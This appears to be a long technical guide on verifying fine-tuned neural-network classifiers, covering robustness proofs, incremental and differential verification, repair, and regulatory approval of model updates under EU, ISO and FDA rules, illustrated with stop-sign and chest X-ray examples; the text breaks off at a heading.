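A proof of local robustness shows that a network gives the same label to a chosen image and to every similar image, even if that label is wrong. The proof covers only images close to the chosen ones, so proving robustness for a thousand images of stop signs does not establish how often the network will fail on the road.

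The permitted changes may also have little to do with driving. Snow on a sign changes some pixels by far more than two levels. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of problems about camera movement in which the permitted shift is about a hundredth of a millimetre. A car travelling at 50 km/h and taking ten images a second moves 1.4 metres between images. Another set places an image generator in front of a classifier of handwritten digits, and the task is to determine whether the classifier is right for every slanted digit the generator can produce within a range. Those changes are closer to a real disturbance, but how realistic the proof is depends on how realistic the generator is.

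A proof may also not hold for the deployed network, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues point out that the classification of inputs very close to a class boundary can change with the details of how the network runs. A carmaker that converts its model for the car's processor therefore needs to verify the converted version, or prove a margin larger than any rounding error.

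### How fine-tuning affects the proof

Suppose fine-tuning lowers the weight on a from 2 to 1.8, or to 1.4.

| Weight on a | Margin on the original image | Lower bound from ranges | True lowest margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Proved |
| 1.8 | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.18 | True, but the simple bound no longer proves it |
| 1.4 | 0.36 | −0.26 | −0.06 | False |

With a weight of 1.4, the network still classifies the original image correctly, so an ordinary regression test would pass. But at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, its output changes to "other".

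With a weight of 1.8, the verifier can still prove the property by splitting the range of x₁. The margin is at least 0.08 when x₁ is between 0.5 and 0.6, and at least 0.34 when it is between 0.6 and 0.7. Both bounds are positive, so the property holds. In this approach, called branch and bound, the verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

Images have too many pixels to split this way, so verifiers usually split on neurons. In one case the input to a ReLU is negative and its output is zero, and in the other the ReLU passes its input on unchanged. With n undecided neurons there are up to 2ⁿ cases, so how long the proof takes depends largely on which neurons the verifier splits.

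### Incremental verification

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the original network's proof to verify the changed network. IVAN stores the tree of cases from the original proof, removes splits that did little to tighten the bounds, and starts verifying the changed network from the cases that remain. If it has to split further, it favours neurons that were useful to split before. In the paper's small example, IVAN needs three bound calculations, compared with nine for verification from scratch. On one handwritten-digit problem, the time fell from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds.

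On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Ugare and colleagues changed the networks, which had between 300 and 9,508 neurons, by storing their weights with fewer digits. For the image classifiers, IVAN was between 1.9 and 4.4 times as fast with 16-bit weights, but only between 1.3 and 2.0 times as fast with 8-bit weights, which are rounded more coarsely.

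IVAN was also tested on networks in which every weight had been changed at random. With changes of 2 per cent, it was 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast as verifying from scratch. At 5 per cent it was slower than verifying from scratch on one of the five networks, and at 10 per cent it was slower on four. A large change can slow verification but does not make the result wrong, because IVAN checks every remaining case with the new weights.

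Ugare and colleagues expect practical fine-tuning to change a network less than the 2 per cent test did, but they did not test a fine-tuned network. A loss that penalises dangerous errors 50 times as heavily could change some weights much more. The carmaker can measure the change before deciding whether the old tree is worth using.

For changes to the last layer alone, they prove that the old splits still settle the property if the size of the change, δ, satisfies

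δ ≤ |LB| / (‖C‖ · η)

Here, LB is the lower bound from the old proof, η is the largest possible length of the feature vector entering the last layer, and C holds the coefficients that define the property. In the tiny network, C is 1, LB is 0.1 and η is √(1.2² + 1.1²), about 1.63, so the limit is about 0.06. Lowering the weight from 2 to 1.95 stays within this limit, but lowering it to 1.8 exceeds it, which is why that change needed a new split.

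Later methods use the old tree differently. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searches first where a counterexample seems most likely. On 1,445 problems from 15 pruned or rounded networks, this was clearly faster than IVAN when a counterexample existed and about as fast when the property held. This suits a team that suspects fine-tuning has broken a property. *MUC-G4* (2025) extracts the smallest sets of contradictory constraints from the old proof and checks whether they still contradict each other in a compressed network.

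#### Proof transfer

A verifier can also reuse the ranges it calculated inside the network. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced proof templates for this purpose. In the tiny network, the ranges for a and b form a template. If another image's values of a and b stay inside those ranges, it also gets the answer "stop", and the verifier can skip the rest of the calculation. Up to 95 per cent of the proofs in that study matched a template.

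Transferring a template to a fine-tuned network requires proving again that the template leads to the right answer. It can then be used for many images. Ugare and colleagues say their earlier work on proof transfer did this, but only for certain changes, such as altered patches and geometric distortions, and with verifiers that may fail to prove a true property.

Reusing templates may speed verification up only slightly, and *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) found that doing so under an existing policy can even slow it down. On one network for handwritten digits, choosing templates based on measurements of the network raised the speed-up from 1.28× to 1.41× with one type of bound and from 1.02× to 1.40× with another.

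Some recent methods for reusing earlier proof work do not apply across fine-tuning. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores combinations of neuron states it has proved impossible, which makes later proofs up to 1.9 times as fast. The method's guarantee holds only if the network stays the same. A carmaker could use it to find the largest safe ε for each stop sign in the adapted model, but would have to discard the stored combinations after the next round of fine-tuning.

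### Differential verification

If a property has already been proved for the source model, it may be enough to prove that the adapted model's outputs are close to the source model's. *ReluDiff* (2020) calculates bounds on the difference between two networks' outputs for the same input. It takes into account how similar the networks are, which calculating each network's output range separately and subtracting one from the other would not.

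In the tiny network, m lies between 0.1 and 1.7 with the old weight, and between −0.02 and 1.46 with a weight of 1.8. Subtracting these ranges shows only that the margin fell by at most 1.72. But the two formulas differ only in the term 0.2a, and a is between 0.6 and 1.2, so the margin fell by between 0.12 and 0.24. The old margin's exact minimum is 0.3, so the new margin is at least 0.06 and the answer is still "stop". The cautious bound of 0.1 would have been too low to prove this, so the team should keep the tightest bounds it obtained for the source model.

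Differential verification has no fixed limit on how much the weights may change, but as they change more, the bound on the difference grows until it exceeds the old margin. According to Ugare and colleagues, *ReluDiff* splits the input ranges when its bounds are too wide, which becomes inefficient for images with thousands of pixels. A follow-up tool from 2020 made the method more scalable.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* applies the idea to networks that developers prune and retrain before release, and examines which kinds of equivalence the method can prove efficiently. It also considers a form of equivalence that depends on the network's confidence. This could suit a carmaker that wants the adapted model to agree with the source model on signs the source model reads confidently. But equivalence is the wrong goal for signs that fine-tuning is meant to correct, and on all other signs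 it preserves the source model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

### Continuous safety verification

Cheng and Yan (2020) tested fine-tuned networks in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*. Their method stores a range for every neuron from the old proof. It then checks, for each layer of the new network, that inputs within the old ranges still produce outputs within the next layer's old ranges. If every layer passes, the old conclusion still holds. Each check involves only one layer, so the checks can run in parallel across many computers.

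When a layer fails its check, the method can check two or more layers together. With a weight of 1.8, the tiny network's output layer fails because the stored ranges allow a margin of −0.02. An exact calculation over both layers finds that the true minimum margin is 0.18, so the property holds. If no combination of layers passes, the team may have to verify the whole network again.

Cheng and Yan used a one-tenth-scale model car whose network finds the next point to steer towards in a camera image. They trained the network on everyday pictures, then replaced its output layer and trained it on images from a race track. They then froze the convolutional layers, which extract features from the image, and fine-tuned the rest four times in succession. Checking the new networks took between 4.2 and 37.5 per cent of the original time, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks.

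The proof covered only the layers after the convolutional ones, because the verification tools of the time could not handle the whole network. It assumed that each feature stayed within a range, which the team set by adding a buffer to the values recorded on the track. A sign classifier could use the same design, with a monitor that raises an alarm when a feature leaves its range. The proof would cover the trainable part of the classifier, but would not show whether the frozen layers produce sensible features for a snow-covered stop sign.

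### Provable repair

Verification may find a counterexample that fine-tuning introduced or failed to remove. Provable repair calculates new weights that are guaranteed to satisfy the property on stated images or regions. In the tiny network with a weight of 1.4, both neurons are active throughout the permitted region. The margin is therefore a linear function of the inputs, and its minimum must lie at a corner of the region. If w is the new weight, the four corners give these conditions:

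| x₁ | x₂ | Condition for "stop" | Required weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8w − 0.7 > 0 | above 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6w − 0.9 > 0 | above 1.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.2w − 0.9 > 0 | above 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0w − 1.1 > 0 | above 1.10 |

Any weight above 1.5 repairs the whole region. With many weights, the conditions are still linear as long as only one layer changes. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the smallest change that satisfies them all, or shows that no change to that layer can.

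Editing an earlier layer is harder because the edit can switch neurons on or off, which makes the conditions nonlinear. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* avoids this by keeping two sets of weights. The old set determines which neurons are active, and the edited set calculates their values. The software in the car would have to run this two-part network instead of an ordinary one.

The guarantee covers only inputs inside the region. Suppose another kind of sign, outside the region, has x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5. With a weight of 1.4, its margin is −0.12 and the network correctly classifies it as "other". Raising the weight to 1.51 corrects the stop sign's classification and leaves this sign correct, with a margin of −0.04. Raising it to 1.6 also corrects the stop sign's classification, but the other sign's margin becomes 0.02 and the car brakes for no reason. A small change reduces such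 damage but doesn't rule it out, so a repaired model needs the same regression check as a fine-tuned one.

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* limits the side effects of repair by adding a small patch network built for the linear region around the faulty input. Leino and colleagues' self-correcting output layer removes the need for repair, but only for rules whose conditions the system can check.

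Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the average loss over thousands of images and can improve the classifier on signs it has never seen, but it may leave a particular known failure uncorrected. Repair corrects every listed failure but gives no reason to expect better results on unlisted ones. It is also poorly suited to large regions. A region in which 100 pixels can vary has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, too many to list, so in practice the list would consist of single images or of lines between two images, such as a clear sign and the same sign in fog. It therefore makes sense to fine-tune first and use repair for the few dangerous errors that remain. Any image used in the repair must be removed from the test set.

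### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The annual neural-network verification competition gives the best comparison of current tools, because the organisers run them all on hardware of equal cost. In July 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, up from eight teams the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with fast bound calculations on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table gives the results that Ladner and colleagues reported for it on six sets of problems.

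| Networks | Parameters in each | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers for small pictures | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| German traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Residual networks, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
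| Residual network, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, full-size photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The organisers of several sets had removed the easy problems, so these shares are not robustness rates. The parameter counts are also a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but its 18 problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. Results on them do not show that the tool could verify thousands of images under larger changes.

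The traffic-sign results should concern the carmaker. Two of the three networks classified more than 95 per cent of German test signs correctly, but high accuracy did not make them robust. The 45 problems allowed each pixel value to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. No tool proved that the classification would stay the same in any of them, and the winning tool found a counterexample in 36. An ordinary sign classifier might do better, because nearly all the weights in these networks are restricted to +1 or −1.

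Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. One network in the competition, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, classified 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and 66.0 per cent of its answers were provably robust to changes of 2/255. For a similar network trained for changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. A carmaker that fine-tuned its classifier this way could prove more of its answers robust, but the classifier could also miss more stop signs.

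Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool and one for the winner. On the vision transformers, one tool reported proofs for all 200 problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. That set contains few or no known counterexamples, so it cannot be used to check whether the extra proofs are false. The second-placed tool had no incorrect results, and its developers had created it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A team that relies on a proof should confirm it with a second, independent verifier. In the long term, the organisers aim to require proofs that a separate program can check.

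These tools still cannot verify many classifiers in use. The ViT-B16 transformer in the medical experiments has about 86 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the vision transformers in the table. The competition also includes larger networks that contain transformers, but only four or five input values can vary in those problems. Full-size object detectors and text guard models with billions of parameters are also too large to verify. The detector in the competition is a cut-down version that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. Nobody can yet prove that a classifier of any size behaves correctly over an input domain such as "stop signs in snow", because nobody has a complete mathematical description of the images in it.

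A small network that sorts cut-out signs, like the map-maker's, is a more realistic candidate. The residual networks in the table have a few million parameters and take images of 32 or 64 pixels a side, and the time limit was 100 seconds per problem. With that limit, checking 200 selected stop signs would take at most 5.6 hours on one machine. The carmaker could repeat the checks after each round of fine-tuning, and might save more time by switching to a newer verifier than by reusing an old proof. If the verifier proved the property for a sign on the source model but not on the adapted model, engineers should investigate that sign even if the adapted model still classifies the original image correctly.

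## When a fine-tuned classifier needs new approval

Suppose a carmaker builds a new braking function by fine-tuning a classifier that nobody has approved for safety use, such as the map-maker's network. There is no earlier approval to update, so the carmaker applies for approval of the new function. But if cars with an approved classifier are already on the road, the carmaker has to find out whether the approval still applies after the weights change.

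Which rules apply depends on whether the product already has approval, not on whether the model is new. Adding a newly fine-tuned classifier to an approved braking function is a change to that function, even if the classifier has never been used in a car.

### Change impact analysis

Under IEC 61508, engineers must analyse how a proposed modification would affect functional safety before making it. The result determines how far back in the life cycle they have to go. Fixing a coding mistake may require only new code and tests, but a changed requirement means returning to the specification. They then repeat the later steps, including verification of the changed module and other affected modules.

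ISO 26262 has a similar process. Each change request states what should change and why. Engineers identify which documents and components the change would affect and how it could affect safety. An authorised person then accepts, rejects or postpones the request.

This saves work when a local edit has local effects, as it usually does in ordinary code, because the team can keep its evidence for the unaffected parts.

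Fine-tuning allows such an argument only in special cases. Suppose the carmaker trains only the output weights for "stop" and keeps the rest fixed. The logits of the other classes stay the same for every image, so an answer can change only to "stop" or from "stop" to something else. A 30 sign that the source model classified correctly can't now be classified as an 80, but it can be misclassified as "stop", and so can every other sign in the input domain. If the carmaker trains any of the shared layers, all the logits can change and even this limited guarantee no longer holds.

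Engineers can still use the analysis to show that components outside the network, such as the camera driver and the brake controller, are unaffected if the inputs, the classes and the program that runs the model stay the same. Inside the network, they should treat every class as affected and repeat the regression checks on all of them. Anything tuned to the old outputs, such as a confidence threshold, also counts as affected.

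The assurance standards determine what engineers must redo after fine-tuning a classifier, but not whether an authority must approve the result. For cars, UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a high-risk AI system goes on the market. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

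Fine-tuning a medical classifier to find another disease clearly alters its purpose, but fine-tuning it to find the same disease more reliably is harder to judge. The European Commission's explanatory *Recital 128* refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new software architecture. The Act requires accuracy and robustness, and fine-tuning may affect both, so the recital, read literally, would include almost any unplanned fine-tuning. The definition itself is narrower because it requires that compliance is actually affected.

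The European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release, if the provider determined the changes at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The recital describes this learning as automatic adaptation, so the exemption does not clearly cover a company that fine-tunes a classifier in its own laboratory and then releases an update. That company has a better argument under the definition, which excludes any change planned in the initial assessment, whether a person or a program carries it out.

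*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a 2026 article on compliance, points out that the Act also does not specify how precisely a provider must describe a future change. "We will retrain the model on new data" would probably be too vague to assess, while a description that lists every future image would be impossible to write.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, amended the AI Act, delaying the start of its high-risk obligations. The table gives the dates as of December 2026, and the two AI Act dates come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

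| Rules | Examples | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Biometrics, recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | Medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Saws, industrial robots | 20 January 2027 |

A high-risk system already on the market when the Act's obligations start to apply to its category is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Fine-tuning an older classifier could therefore bring it under the Act.

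### Machines that learn and machines that people modify

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the Machinery Directive. Its list of products that an outside body must assess includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This would include a camera system that stops a saw blade when it detects a hand nearby and that keeps learning to recognise hands.

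It is less clear whether the category includes a classifier whose weights stay fixed between releases, because the regulation does not define "self-evolving". Such a classifier gets its behaviour from machine learning but does not evolve by itself. A manufacturer that plans to fine-tune it should settle the question with an assessment body before the first sale.

The regulation also defines substantial modification, more narrowly than the AI Act does. The change can be physical or digital, but the manufacturer must not have planned it, and it must create a hazard or increase a risk. It must also make further protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a modification generally takes on the manufacturer's legal duties.

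Suppose a factory fine-tunes the saw's classifier on pictures of its workers' gloves, and the risk increases because the classifier now misses 2 per cent of bare hands instead of 0.5 per cent. The modification is substantial if the factory has to connect a light curtain to the control system to make the saw safe again, but it may not be if restoring the old weights is enough, even though the saw was more dangerous in the meantime. The definition of a substantial modification is therefore a poor test of whether fine-tuning needs a safety review.

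When an outside body has examined and certified a machine type, the manufacturer must tell that body about changes that may affect the machine's compliance, even if they are not substantial modifications. The regulation also requires a log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, which must remain available for five years after each upload.

The 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies the full high-risk rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that, in principle, a machine maker will not need a separate assessment under the Act. Instead, the Commission must add many of the Act's requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The list in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* includes the technical requirements, quality management and monitoring after sale, but not Article 43, which contains the exemption for planned changes.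 A machine maker should therefore use the Machinery Regulation's own definition of substantial modification rather than rely on that exemption.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

In the US, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the manufacturer get permission for specified changes in advance. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022. The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which keeps the three parts from the December 2024 version.

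The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description also states how often updates will happen, whether they are automatic, and whether every device receives the same version.

The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria in advance and compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent previous version. If a change fails for a reason related to the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change.

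The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. This matters for fine-tuning because two updates that are harmless alone can interact in the same layers.

A plan becomes valid only when the FDA authorises it together with the device, and changing the plan later usually requires another submission. A team working on its first approval therefore has to predict which kinds of fine-tuning it will need. Changes too minor to require a submission don't belong in the plan. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *PCCPs* that Jessica Paulsen of the FDA's digital health centre made the same point at a 2025 conference and advised manufacturers to give reviewers enough detail to trust the changes.

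### A new scanner and a new disease

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a classifier that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its authorised plan allows it to be retrained to find more misplaced tubes and to be used with additional X-ray machines.

Suppose the manufacturer fine-tunes the classifier for a new machine, and the plan allows sensitivity, the share of misplaced tubes found, to differ by at most 3 percentage points. The figures in this example are invented. The original version found 920 of 1,000 misplaced tubes on the old machines, and the adapted version finds 925 of 1,000 on the new one, a difference of 0.5 points. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference, −1.5 to +2.5 points, is within the 3-point margin.

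The manufacturer also has to check that the old machines have not suffered. On the original 1,000 images, the adapted version finds 15 tubes that the original missed, and misses 20 that the original found. With b = 20 losses, c = 15 gains and n = 1,000, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n ≈ 0.0059

or 0.59 points. Sensitivity fell by 0.5 points, and the lower 95 per cent confidence bound is −0.5 − 1.645 × 0.59, or about −1.5 points. This passes too. If false alarms and the plan's other criteria are also acceptable, the manufacturer can update the instructions, record the change and release the new version without a submission.

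Next, the manufacturer uses the same images to train the classifier to recognise pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. In the FDA's example, the new function is as accurate as the old one, but it still needs a new submission because the plan did not include it. Including it would probably not have avoided the new submission. The law requires planned changes to stay within the device's intended use, and the FDA considers most new medical indications too difficult to assess in advance.

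The table adds two variations based on the FDA's examples for other devices.

| Change | What the manufacturer must do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for an X-ray machine within the plan's specifications | Follow the plan | The FDA has authorised both the change and the test |
| The same retraining, with a different method of establishing the correct answers | Make a new submission | The manufacturer departed from the protocol |
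| Using images from a different technology, such as CT | Make a new submission | The plan covers only X-ray machines |
| Recognising pneumothorax | Make a new submission | The device has a new medical use |

Under the EU's AI Act, the scanner update could avoid a new assessment if the manufacturer planned it, but adding the new disease would require one because it would change the intended purpose. EU medical device law has a separate test for significant changes, so a change that needs no new assessment under one law may still need one under the other. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* describes a proposal to add predetermined plans to device law, which would make the two laws more alike.

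### How manufacturers have used the plans

Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) so far. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that public records for 72 per cent of the plans mentioned all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

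Predetermined change control plans are becoming more common in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* identified 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain both, but hospitals cannot check. For 9 of the 34 devices, the FDA's database and the device summary did not match, so counts of plans are uncertain.

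There is little published evidence on what happens when a manufacturer carries out a plan. One exception is *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), which compares the authorised version of Fibresolve with an update made under its plan. Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, and several of the researchers work for its maker. The update added a second network and used the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan. A plan can therefore permit a much larger change than brief fine-tuning.

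| 300 patients | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease, correctly identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it, correctly identified | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The update passed its test, which required ruling out a loss of 10 percentage points on either measure. A McNemar test gave p = 1.00, but it compared only the number of patients each version classified as positive, which was 63 for both. The published figures imply that the versions disagreed on 10 patients, of whom the update classified 8 correctly and the original 2. An exact test on those 10 gives p = 0.11, so the improvement could be due to chance.

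The researchers reused the 300 patients from the original validation study. Testing both versions on the same scans made the comparison precise, but a fresh sample would have given better evidence about new patients. A margin of 10 percentage points is also wide for a test that finds only 41 per cent of cases, because a drop that large would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it now detects.

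### Faster corrections or gradual drift

Supporters of advance approval point to the harm done while a known error waits for review. If a classifier misses five misplaced tubes a week across all its hospitals because of a fault that fine-tuning would fix, a six-month delay means about 130 more missed tubes. Dabek and colleagues describe the low use of plans as a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. The article on EU reform says the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to keep a fixed model, which can become less accurate as patients and equipment change.

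The main worry is that a device will gradually drift from the version the authority reviewed. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises this about algorithms that continue to learn, but a series of manual updates can have the same effect. Suppose the carmaker's approved classifier misses 0.2 per cent of stop signs, and each update is allowed to miss up to 0.1 percentage points more than the version before it. Four updates could raise the rate to 0.6 per cent, above the limit of 0.5 per cent, even though every update passed. If each update had to stay within 0.1 points of the original instead, the rate could never exceed 0.3 per cent.

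The FDA recommends testing against both the original and the latest version, which deals with this kind of drift if the margins are tight and the tests are large enough. But the original does not always remain the reference point. When a manufacturer makes a later submission, the FDA does not intend to re-review changes made under the plan. Once the FDA clears the modified device, that device can serve as the comparison for later ones.

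Negative flips can also accumulate over several updates while the error rate stays constant. Suppose a classifier misreads 2 per cent of signs, and each of ten updates corrects errors on 0.1 per cent of signs and introduces errors on another 0.1 per cent. The final version still misreads 2 per cent of signs, but up to half of those could be signs that the approved version read correctly. Drivers and engineers who had learned where the approved version was weak would not expect these new errors.

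A carmaker that plans regular updates can save the approved version's outputs on a fixed set of images, then count the dangerous errors each update makes that the approved version did not. It can also set a total for these errors that triggers a full review, even if each update passed on its own. Because the fixed set is reused, the team also needs fresh images and has to run the approved version on them for comparison.

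## Writing the safety case for the adapted model

A safety case states claims about the system and gives the evidence for each, so that an assessor can see what a confusion matrix, a set of proofs and a training log are together meant to show. Developers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard diagram format in which a broad claim branches into narrower ones until evidence supports each one directly. The diagram also records the context in which a claim holds, the assumptions behind it and the reasons for dividing it in a particular way.

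For the braking function, the top claim might be that the sign classifier meets its safety requirements on the roads where the function is available. A narrower claim, supported by a test on new signs, might be that it misses at most 0.5 per cent of stop signs. Reviewers then look for reasons why a claim could be false, known as defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes two workshops held with outside experts to find them. One defeater for an adapted model is that the source model may have been trained on the test signs. Another is that the car may run a different version of the network from the one that passed the tests.

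### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, the University of York's method, covers the learned component's part of the safety case. It provides argument diagrams with blanks to fill in, and six stages of work that developers repeat as they find problems. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system, counts 34 evidence documents and other artefacts. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) treat the reuse of a trained network as one of many decisions to record during development, but the source model affects every stage.

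In the first stage, developers describe the system, its surroundings and the component's role, and decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet. They do not yet refer to neural networks in these requirements. A team that starts from an existing model should write a new description for the braking function instead of copying the old one, and list every difference between the braking function and the model's original task.

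The second stage turns those requirements into measurable ones for the model. They must cover performance and robustness (the ability to keep working on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data). Experts can review them, or developers can simulate a system that only just meets them and check whether it behaves safely. For an adapted model, the team should add a limit on new dangerous errors.

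Stage three concerns data, which must be relevant to the new use, accurately labelled, balanced and complete. The AMLAS guidance cites a study of labelling in which a model for retinal disease made 30 per cent fewer errors after three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a stricter rule, under which at least three experts check each skin image and label any doubtful one as cancerous. This should reduce missed cancers but could also make the classifier raise more false alarms.

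Developers who reuse existing images must explain in a log why the images suit the new use. The log should also cover the source model's training images, or record a gap if nobody can describe them. A separate team collects the verification images, looking for realistic ways to make the model fail, and doesn't show these images to the developers.

In stage four of AMLAS, developers train the model and record their choices of network, settings, thresholds and tools. For an adapted model, the first choice to record is the source model, including its exact version. The AMLAS argument includes a claim that the training process was appropriate. Developers can support this claim for their own fine-tuning, but they need the supplier's records to support it for the earlier training, so it makes sense to write a separate claim for each.

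In the fifth stage, developers must provide at least one independent test or proof for every requirement. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so they cannot use the source model's results for this. In the sixth stage, they put the model on its real hardware and connect it to the rest of the system. They must repeat this stage for every later update, including a brief round of fine-tuning.

### BSI's stop-sign example

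A worked example from BSI, Britain's national standards body, shows what such an argument looks like under PAS 8800. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, describes a detector that finds road signs in camera images and classifies them for a self-driving vehicle in the UK. The vehicle's hazard analysis leads to three requirements:

- The detector finds stop signs on the vehicle's path in 95 per cent of the images taken within 80 metres of one.
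- The probability of detecting a stop sign where none exists is below 1 per cent in each image.
- The detector places each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins combines them into one requirement, that the model reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 on stop signs. A second requirement is that the model maintain this score at stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

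The dataset contains about 52,000 images of German road signs in 43 classes. The developers remove signs that do not exist in the UK, merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs. They argue that the German camera is comparable to the new vehicle's and has the same resolution. They add artificial images of heavy rain because real ones are too scarce. They set aside a fifth of each class for internal tests.

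Training starts from a network that an autonomous truck used for perception. Hawkins justifies this on the grounds that the truck and the new vehicle encounter sufficiently similar scenes. The truck's weights should therefore be close enough to those the new vehicle needs that starting from them speeds up learning without compromising the safety requirements. The developers train many candidates, keep those that meet both model requirements on the internal test images, and choose the one with the best compromise between missed signs and false detections.

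People who were not involved in development create the verification set. It contains extra images at the extremes of each condition and combinations that experts consider difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The developers then add artificial haze to images and find that the selected model still achieves the required score up to a haze level of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

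The example traces requirements through to data and tests, which makes it a useful outline for a real project. Hawkins states that it does not address every requirement of PAS 8800. It assumes that other work deals with random hardware failures and with systematic faults in the computer that runs the model. It also shows only one pass through a process that developers would normally repeat many times.

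### Weak points in the argument

#### The truck's weights

Hawkins gives no measurements showing that the driving scenes are similar. Paterson and colleagues, who use almost the same example, write only that they "believe" the features are similar. A truck's camera usually sits higher than a car's, and a truck that drove mainly on motorways would have passed few stop signs. The developers could run the truck's network unchanged on images from the new vehicle and compare its errors across conditions.

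Even if the scenes are similar, this explains only why training might be faster. The argument does not cover other things the old weights might carry over, such as a tendency to miss half-hidden signs or a response to a hidden trigger. A stronger safety case would include a separate claim, with its own evidence, about the truck network's origin and training data.

#### The combined score

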